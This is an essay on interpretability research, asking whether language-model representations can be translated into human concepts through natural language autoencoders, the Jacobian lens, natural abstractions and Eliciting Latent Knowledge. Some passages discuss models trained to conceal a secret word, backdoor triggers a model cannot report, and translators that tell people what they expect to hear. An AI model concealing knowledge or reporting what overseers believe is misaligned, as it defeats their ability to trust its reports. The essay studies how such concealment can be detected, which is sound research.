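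Better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained several of these autoencoders for Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. Every score rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or how the model might have solved a maths problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving. They suggest that training may replace information useful to a reader with information more useful for rebuilding the activation.

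The researchers also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Doing this throughout training reduced false claims but made the descriptions vague. Doing it only briefly at the end made the claims more accurate without much loss of detail.

In the same study, descriptions brought out knowledge that the model could not state when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's native language, a writer's age group or the period of a book, with 32 different wordings of the question. For almost every wording, it did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. None of this knowledge is foreign, since a native language is a familiar concept, and the larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. (The study is not independent of Anthropic, where Mossing works and also helped to develop the original method.)

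Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide evidence from outside the company. They studied models trained to conceal a secret word, and subtracted the original model's activations from the concealing model's. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models.

The descriptions have been less successful at showing what a model would have done under different conditions. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the descriptions showed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither their improvements nor training beyond the first 100 steps helped. They also cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than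 reading the transcript. This is a serious limit because a translation should let people predict how the network uses a representation, as well as tell them what it contains.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle also turns an activation into words, but it answers a specific question, such as what language the text is in. Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answers. Like a probe, it therefore depends on topics that someone has thought of, although it may generalise to new questions.

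The question can also prompt an invented answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked their oracle about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an unrelated story about memorable brand names. Simple wording changes shifted the oracle's scores by up to 10%. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle asked whether a model was about to answer A or B scored an AUC of 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. An autoencoder's description is less open to this kind of suggestion because the verbaliser receives the same general instructions every time.

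### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens doesn't write descriptions, which leaves less room for fabrication. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by asking how much a small change to an activation in the middle of the model would raise or lower the probability of each word, at the same position or a later one.

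A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues calculated one from a chosen layer to the final layer and averaged it over 1,000 texts:

*J* = E[∂*h*′ / ∂*h*]

Here *h* is the activation at the chosen layer and position, and *h*′ is the final layer's activation at the same position or a later one. To read a new activation, the lens multiplies it by *J*, then applies the model's usual last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every token:

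lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* norm(*Jh*))

The function norm rescales the result, *U* holds the weights that score each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation tends to make the model output, on average across many contexts.

Suppose a layer has two units. Raising unit 1 by 0.01 raises the score for "spider" by 0.03 in one text and by 0.01 in another, so its average effect is 2 per unit of change. Raising unit 2 by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02 in the first text but lowers it by 0.02 in the second, so its average effect is 0. The direction for "spider" is then (2, 0), and an activation of (0.5, 0.9) gets a spider score of 1 before rescaling. Averaging removes unit 2's effect, which depended on the text, and keeps the effect that both texts share.

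The lens can show the steps a model takes to reach an answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts of activation along the directions for "spider" and "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

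### The verbalisable part of an activation

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than a layer has dimensions, so combining the directions for all the tokens could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count as verbalisable only what they can reproduce by adding positive multiples of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. They call the set of such activations the J-space. At each layer they tested, it explained less than 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

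The small verbalisable part of a representation has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of a concept, such as a sport, by averaging activations, without using the lens. They split it into a verbalisable part, which held only 6 to 7% of its variance, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of a sport and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another sport using only one of the two parts. They did a similar experiment with hidden steps like "spider", where the verbalisable part held about 10 to 15% of the variance.

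| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest answers | Final answer follows the new hidden step |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions for the two words | 88% | 60% |
| Verbalisable part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the verbalisable part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The method partly guarantees the results in the first column, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. The second column is more informative, because there the model had to use the hidden step to work out something else. The verbalisable part still accounted for most of the effect. When the rest of the representation changed the answer, it did so mostly by altering the verbalisable part in later layers.

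### What the model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the verbalisable part more generally. They removed the ten most active lens directions at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 remained fluent. It could still judge whether a sentence was grammatical, recognise its sentiment, and find an answer stated in a passage, and it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions.

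The altered model could no longer manage tasks in which it had to hold an unstated idea and build on it. Its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero under the strongest version of the alteration. It did worse than an unaltered Haiku 4.5 at translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. Its performance on maths problems suffered much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

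A model can use the same information both to answer questions and to continue a text. In one experiment, a model read a passage in Spanish, and researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the verbalisable part of its activations. When asked for the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. The model must therefore have a second representation of the language, or a second route from the same representation, that it uses for writing but not for answering questions.

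Gurnee and colleagues compare this division with global workspace theory. According to the theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and people can report only the small selection of information that the brain makes available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed a leading version of the theory, describe the finding in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) as a reportable set of representations in a band of middle layers. Their commentary grew out of several rounds of discussion with Anthropic, which revised its own paper partly in response to their questions.

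People, like language models, rely on a great deal that they can't report. Most English speakers say "a big red car" rather than "a red big car" and can't explain why, but linguists can describe the rule. So a system's inability to report one of its own representations is not evidence that people couldn't understand that representation.

### How well the lens holds up

Neel Nanda, who led the studies of the addition and Othello networks, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* and reproduced some of it on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda found the hidden-step experiments the most convincing. One alternative explanation for their results is that swapping "France" for "China" works only because the direction for "France" already contains some of "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues had found that swapping the hidden step took effect in earlier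 layers than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. But in some of the Qwen prompts Nanda examined, the two swaps were about equally effective.

Nanda considers the lens a rough approximation of the model's real working memory and expects it to miss some concepts and show others that are not there. A reader who commented on the review had tested whether the lens could identify cases in which a model silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a simple method based on counting the words in the transcript. The margin was too small to meet the standard the reader had set in advance.

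Two mathematical analyses help explain what the lens detects. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the measured effects come from a small share of position pairs, and proposes discarding the other pairs as noise. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that each word's direction is a mixture of more basic directions along which the model responds consistently across texts. The weights in the mixture depend on how well each response lines up with the word. The lens therefore divides an activation according to the model's vocabulary, but the model itself may divide it differently.

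### Whether the rest is foreign

Much of what the lens leaves unverbalised seems to be routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens directions with features from sparse autoencoders. Only a small fraction of the features aligned with the verbalisable part, and most of the others were low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping. The lens also shows almost nothing readable in the first third of the model's layers, where the model is still processing its input, although the lens may just work badly there.

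The 2025 study of line breaks had already translated one item in the remainder. It found that a Claude model stores the number of characters in a line as a position on a twisting curve. When Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Changing any verbalisable count in the forties to one in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When they asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same change turned an answer of 46 into 65. The count that the model uses for line breaks is therefore outside the verbalisable part, but people can understand it completely, even though its code is unfamiliar.

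Routine processing can't be the whole explanation, because more than 90% of the variance in the representation of an ordinary concept, such as a sport, was also outside the verbalisable part. Nobody has worked out what all of that variance represents. Some of it may be associations with the concept, or details of how the model uses the word in a sentence. Some may be verbalisable content that the lens misses because it only has directions for single tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to read out concepts whose names take several tokens.

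Even a lens for longer phrases would be limited to existing words. An unnamed concept has no token, so it would appear as a cluster of loosely related words or not at all. It could be in the remainder, but researchers cannot use the lens to distinguish it from grammar.

Descriptions from natural language autoencoders recover 60 to 80% of the variance in an activation, far more than the lens's verbalisable part covers. The two figures come from different models and methods, but they offer some indirect evidence that much of what the lens leaves out correlates with things English can describe, such as a sentence's topic, style and grammar. This correlation is weaker than a translation, because the reconstructor is a copy of the model's own early and middle layers and can regenerate the accompanying codes from a description even if nobody understands them.

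The 20 to 40% that the descriptions do not recover could be detail that would take more than 500 tokens to describe, errors by either copy, or content that the model cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the last possibility and mention backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. A model may be unable to state its own trigger even when researchers can detect it by other methods. The trigger could be an ordinary phrase, in which case the model would be unable to report something that people would understand at once.

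## What makes a representation translatable

The nine attempts to read a network's representations varied widely in how much they explained. The most successful gave a nearly complete account of how a network adds numbers, and the least successful gave no account of the faint patterns that fool image classifiers.

| Case | Does it recur across networks? | Does changing it change behaviour? | Kind of foreignness | How far translation got |
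|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units for trees | Similar units appear in several networks | Yes | Little for labelled units, unclear for the rest | People agreed on a word for 39% of one layer |
| Dimensions of 162 vision networks | Some in most networks, others in few | Not tested | Unclear for those nobody could label | Labels for 96% of the most universal, 22% of the least |
| Faint patterns in photographs | Yes, given the same training task | Yes | Unclear, possibly unnamed concepts | None |
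| Overlapping features | Often, if the features are correlated | Yes, in small networks | Unfamiliar code | Complete in small networks only |
| Patterns tested on people | Altered pictures fool other networks, most metamers don't carry over | Strongly in networks, slightly in people | Unclear | None |
| Addition and Othello | Often, with variations | Yes | Unfamiliar code | Nearly complete |
| Chess plans and signs of sex in the eye | Unknown | Not tested | Possible unnamed concepts | People improved but did not match the machine |
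| Sparse autoencoder features | Tested only between autoencoders for one model, where many don't | Often | Mostly familiar, remainder unclear | Many good labels, some wrong |
| Activations turned into words | Not compared | Yes | Mostly familiar, remainder unclear | Main themes, with some false details |

Researchers have almost completely translated only codes that stored something people already understood, such as a sum or the state of a board. They could also calculate the right value for any input, so they could test a guess about the code on thousands of examples, then change the activations and see whether the output changed as predicted. The faint patterns in photographs recur and influence behaviour, but nobody has translated them, so those two properties are not enough. The network did not have to be small, since the character count on a curve came from a commercial language model.

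None of the complete translations involved content that was new to people, so these cases alone can't show whether such content is translatable. Its translatability depends partly on where concepts come from.

### Why "tree" might be a natural concept

The best general reason for optimism about translation is the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims. The first is that the information about a system that matters far away from it is much smaller than a full description of the system. The second is that these small summaries are the concepts people use. The third is that many kinds of learner will find roughly the same summaries. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis also predicts that networks converge, but Wentworth's hypothesis adds that they converge on human concepts.

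Wentworth's main example is the concept "tree". *Alignment By Default* starts from a simulation of every molecule in a forest. The simulation contains all the information about the trees, but no part of it represents "tree", and picking out the trees would be difficult. Good predictions therefore don't require a simple representation of trees. Yet image networks often have one, in a single unit or along a single direction.

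Wentworth argues that the exact positions of a tree's molecules have no detectable effect on anything far away, because random disturbances in between mask it. The concept "tree" leaves out such details and keeps the information that is still detectable at a distance, including anything an observer can learn about other trees from one tree. A system with limited memory can't track every molecule, so it does better to store this summary.

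There is also some evidence from human languages. A reader of an essay by Sam and Jan, two alignment researchers, pointed to anthropological work on how people classify living things. Most preliterate cultures have a word for "tree", but not for "plant" or "animal". That supports the choice of "tree" as an example. It also suggests that some concepts that seem just as obvious to a modern reader, such as "plant", are not named in every culture.

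### When one agent's concept is a function of another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. They may explain these observations with different latent variables, which are quantities in an agent's model that the agent doesn't observe directly. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

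1. Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).
2. Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

Temperature is a natural latent for two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium, at least approximately. Either region is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in the other.

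The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's variables both mediate. Alice can then be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

An example with trees shows why. Suppose every plantation contains a single species, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are photographs of two different trees in the same plantation. Each photograph shows the species clearly, and the two photographs share nothing else. Alice's variable is the species, which meets both conditions. Suppose Bob's variable records only whether the trees are broadleaved, and half of the broadleaved plantations are oak and half are beech. If this variable mediated, then among broadleaved pairs the species in one photograph would give no clue to the species in the other, and half of the pairs would show an oak and a beech. But both trees in a pair are always the same species. Any variable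 that mediates must therefore distinguish oak from beech, whatever else it records, and Alice can compute the species from it.

To see why only natural latents come with this guarantee, suppose Bob uses the entire first photograph as a variable. It mediates trivially, and so does the entire second photograph. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each photograph must be enough to determine it, which is the redundancy condition. A comment on *Natural Latents* explains why Alice's variable must also mediate. Otherwise it could be a constant, which is a function of anything but explains nothing. (*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a more compact proof of the step from mediation and redundancy to translation.)

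Real concepts usually meet the conditions only roughly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version. They measure errors in bits, where a fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty. If mediation is off by *ε*₁ and redundancy by *ε*₂, the uncertainty that remains after translation is at most *ε*₁ + 2*ε*₂. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Someone who has seen only the second batch can usually tell which it was, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the batches, so *ε*₁ is 0. The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias can also tell, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

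This result is less helpful than it seems for a person trying to understand a network, because one variable can be a function of another and still be hard to read from it. A simulation of every molecule in a forest also mediates between distant parts of the forest, so it determines every natural latent, but finding the trees in it is still hard. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which variables.

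The guarantee also covers only natural latents, which do not exist for every pair of observations. If Alice is a person, the theorem implies that her natural concepts are somewhere in the network's model, but not that she can express everything else the network represents. The theorem also requires both agents to make the same predictions. People and image classifiers make very different predictions from the faint patterns in photographs, so the theorem doesn't apply to that case, the most puzzling of the nine.

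### Whether concepts depend on the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when systems share concepts, they do so mostly because they are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", however well it learns.

Goals can have the same effect. In a simple game, a player can turn each pixel of a 6 by 6 grid black or white. One player earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, it could store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels, but if its program has to be short, it will do better with the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". Another player has the same view of the grid and the same memory limit, but earns points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central square, so it needs the concepts "rim" and "centre" instead.

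In the comments, a defender of the hypothesis agreed that systems have to share an environment, but expected differences in their senses to matter less as the systems become more capable. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts once people could build instruments. Differences in goals shouldn't matter much either, provided that the goals require broad abilities. The defender's reason is that a system can avoid natural concepts only by simulating everything in detail, which takes an enormous amount of computation, or by accepting wrong answers. Another reader added that if both players shared one board, each would need the other's concepts to predict its moves.

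The comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* contain a harder example. Traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this, and some thought the island was a refuge for emergencies. The reply was that needs and values influence which concepts people use, but not which ones are available. On this view, the available concepts form a discrete set. Someone may lack the concept "tree", but there is no continuous range of slightly different tree-like concepts, which would explain why people can learn a word from a few examples. Anthropologists can now describe the navigators' method, so the imagined island was an unnamed concept for them rather than an inexpressible one.

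The results from networks are compatible with both positions. People understand most of the dimensions that most vision networks share, but people also took the photographs and chose most of the tasks. An image classifier resembles a player in the pixel game because it is rewarded only for correct labels. A critic would expect it to pick up patterns that people ignore, while a defender could say its abilities are too narrow to test the hypothesis. AlphaZero learned without human games, but it only plays board games. A fair test would need a system with broad abilities and data that people had not selected, and none of the nine cases involved such a system.

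### Representations with no human counterpart

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that some representations will resist translation. They call a distinction a "xeno-representation" if a language model represents and uses it but people have no adequate concept for it. If *M* is everything the model represents and *H* is the part that people can relate to their own concepts, the xeno-representations are the rest, *M* \ *H*.

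This definition includes both unnamed concepts and inexpressible distinctions, since a concept that people merely lack today would also fall outside *H*. Pierucci and colleagues sometimes write as if they mean only distinctions that people could never grasp.

Locating a representation is different from interpreting it. Researchers have located a representation when they can find it reliably, measure when it is active, and change it with repeatable effects. They have interpreted it when they can say in human terms what it distinguishes. For example, a pattern might become active for certain mathematical proofs, musical passages and social situations. Strengthening it might change the model's choice of words and its plans, and suppressing it might remove these effects. Researchers could establish all this and still not know what the pattern represents.

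Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for patterns that recur across many inputs, affect the model's behaviour, and keep receiving weak or inconsistent labels despite being stable. They recommend comparing each change with a random change of the same size. They also recommend testing candidates on fresh data, because a search through many patterns and possible effects will turn up some striking coincidences.

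These are sensible tests of whether a pattern matters, but some unfamiliar codes would also pass them. The line-break features in Claude 3.5 Haiku had vague labels until researchers recognised that they were parts of one curve. The code for multiplication modulo 113 looked like noise until Nguyen put the numbers in a different order. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation, and all their examples so far are hypothetical. One, the "echoid", makes distant words in a text more likely to share a letter, a rule that is strange but easy to state.

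Pierucci and colleagues also suggest why researchers keep finding familiar concepts. Probes need labelled examples, and Network Dissection needs a list of concepts. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers usually judge its results by how easily they can label them. Such methods will mostly find human concepts, whatever else a model contains. Pierucci and colleagues compare the lack of unfamiliar concepts to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of aliens in such a vast universe. Their answer is that interpretability researchers have mostly been looking in the wrong places.

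This bias is only part of the explanation. *Asking without Telling* (2020) describes a probe that received only yes-or-no labels and had to sort the inputs into unlabelled subgroups before answering. In the language models BERT and ELMo, the subgroups reflected the familiar distinction between names of people and other names. They also reflected distinctions that were missing from the standard lists but still easy to name, such as large numbers versus small ones. People still had to choose the yes-or-no question and recognise what the inputs in each subgroup had in common, so the method reduces the bias without removing it.

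### Counting the possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that a model has far more possible distinctions than people have descriptions. They define a property as any set of a layer's possible activations. If there are infinitely many possible activations, the number of such sets is uncountable, so even an infinite list could not include them all. An infinite list could include every written description, because each is a finite string of symbols. Some properties must therefore have no description.

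Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so a layer has a finite number *N* of possible activations and 2^*N* properties. A person could describe a property by listing the activations it contains, but most lists would be far too long to use. For example, a layer of ten units that are each either on or off has 1,024 possible activations and about 10^308 properties. An alphabet of 100 characters allows only about 10^200 texts of up to 100 characters, so at most one property in 10^108 could have a description that short.

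However, Pierucci and colleagues concede that most of these properties are arbitrary sets that the network neither tracks nor uses, so they are not representations. The argument also doesn't show how many of the remaining properties people could describe.

The concession weakens the argument more than they acknowledge. A trained network is itself a finite description, consisting of a file of weights and a program that runs it. Anyone can specify a distinction the network computes by pointing to the relevant part of that file, so no such network computes a property that has no finite description. The same count would apply to the possible states of a human brain, and nobody would conclude from it that people have thoughts they can't explain to each other.

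The length of the description is a more serious obstacle. A person can't understand a network by reading billions of weights, so a useful description must be much shorter and still predict what the network does. For the addition network, a formula with five frequencies replaced almost everything in the weights. Nobody has found a comparably short description of the faint patterns in photographs, and counting can't establish whether one exists.

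### Quine and Davidson on translation

The philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson studied a similar problem in human languages. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", because one is never present without the other. Asking more questions wouldn't settle which, because the linguist would have to translate the words in those questions too, and she could adjust their translations to suit either meaning. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers say and do, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

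Wentworth and Lorell mention a related idea of Quine's, that models can make identical predictions with very different internal structures. Their theorem limits how different the structures can be, but it doesn't settle whether a variable means "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", because both are present on exactly the same occasions and so are the same variable. This hardly matters for interpretability, since if two descriptions of a feature predict its activity and its effects equally well in every possible test, either will do as a translation. Most ambiguities in networks are easier to resolve. For example, a picture of a shiny tube that isn't a plane can show whether a unit detects planes or shiny tubes.

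Davidson asked whether a language could be impossible to translate at all, the opposite of Quine's worry about having too many translations. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he argued that we could never have good evidence of such a language, because to recognise sounds as speech, we have to connect them with what the speakers believe and mean, and that already requires some translation.

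Davidson made a similar argument about partial failures. Suppose a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl. Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use the word "yawl" differently. We can decide between these explanations only by assuming that we agree about most other things. The tree feature that responds to a lamp post raises the same problem.

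Davidson's linguist can only watch and listen, but researchers can delete part of a network and measure what changes. They can therefore show that a pattern affects the network's behavior before they have translated any of it, which is a kind of evidence that Davidson's argument doesn't cover. This evidence alone doesn't show that the pattern represents anything. Deleting a step that rescales activations would also disrupt a network, even though that step doesn't stand for anything.

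To establish that the pattern is a representation, researchers must also show that it tracks some regularity in the input, as Pierucci and colleagues require. This partly restores Davidson's point, because the more precisely they can describe that regularity, the closer they are to translating the pattern.

People may still be able to use a representation that they cannot describe. Suppose a pattern in a network reliably predicts which new proteins will fold properly, but researchers can only find out whether it will be active for a given protein by running the network. They would have good evidence that the pattern tracks something real, even though they couldn't say what the proteins have in common. Locating and steering representations therefore answers part of Davidson's argument, because it could provide evidence of a representation that nobody can yet translate. It could not show that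 translation is impossible, because a concept that people could learn but haven't yet learned would give the same results.

### A translator that reports what people believe

Researchers could train another network to translate a network instead of doing it themselves. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe a problem with this approach in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might represent the theft internally, but people watching the video would still see a diamond.

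To find out what the AI represents, the researchers train a translator that reads its activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can only train it on cases where they think they know the answer. A translator that reports what the AI represents would do well in training, but so would one that works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give different answers only when people are wrong, which is when they most need a translator.

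In a dialogue by Sam and Jan, a person points out some trees to an AI, which notices that one of them is made of papier-mâché. An honest translator would say that it isn't a tree. But if the person who labels the training data also mistakes it for a tree, training will penalise the honest answer and reward the false one.

*Alignment By Default* describes a similar risk, that an AI being taught what people value may instead learn to predict how people produce the data. Wentworth hopes the data might be good enough to point to the right concept but too noisy for the AI to learn how people produced it, but concedes that this middle ground may not exist.

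Christiano and colleagues argue that rewarding simplicity may not favour an honest translator over one that predicts what a person would think. The honest translator may be more complicated, because it has to connect everything the AI represents with human concepts, while the other only needs a model of people. They also considered penalising slow translators, which could favour an honest one because it can reuse what the AI has already worked out. But if the AI's concepts are very different from human ones, translating them could take longer than predicting what a person would think.

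Some existing methods face a version of this problem. Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know, and natural language autoencoders start by imitating another model's guesses. The autoencoders' later training rewards them for including information that a reader of the text would miss, but it hardly penalises false statements.

Researchers can test a translator on cases where they know its training labels would be wrong. For example, they could photograph papier-mâché trees, train the translator on labels from people who mistook them for real trees, and see whether it ever reports a difference between the two. The experiments on models that conceal a secret word are similar, because the researchers knew the word.

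No such test is available for an unnamed concept, because nobody knows the right answer. The training incentives are probably worse too. If Wentworth is right about "tree", an honest translator may need only a dot product to report it. To report a foreign representation, the translator would have to construct an explanation that people have never heard. A translator that imitates human beliefs could instead give the nearest familiar answer, and the people training it would have no reason to mark that answer wrong.
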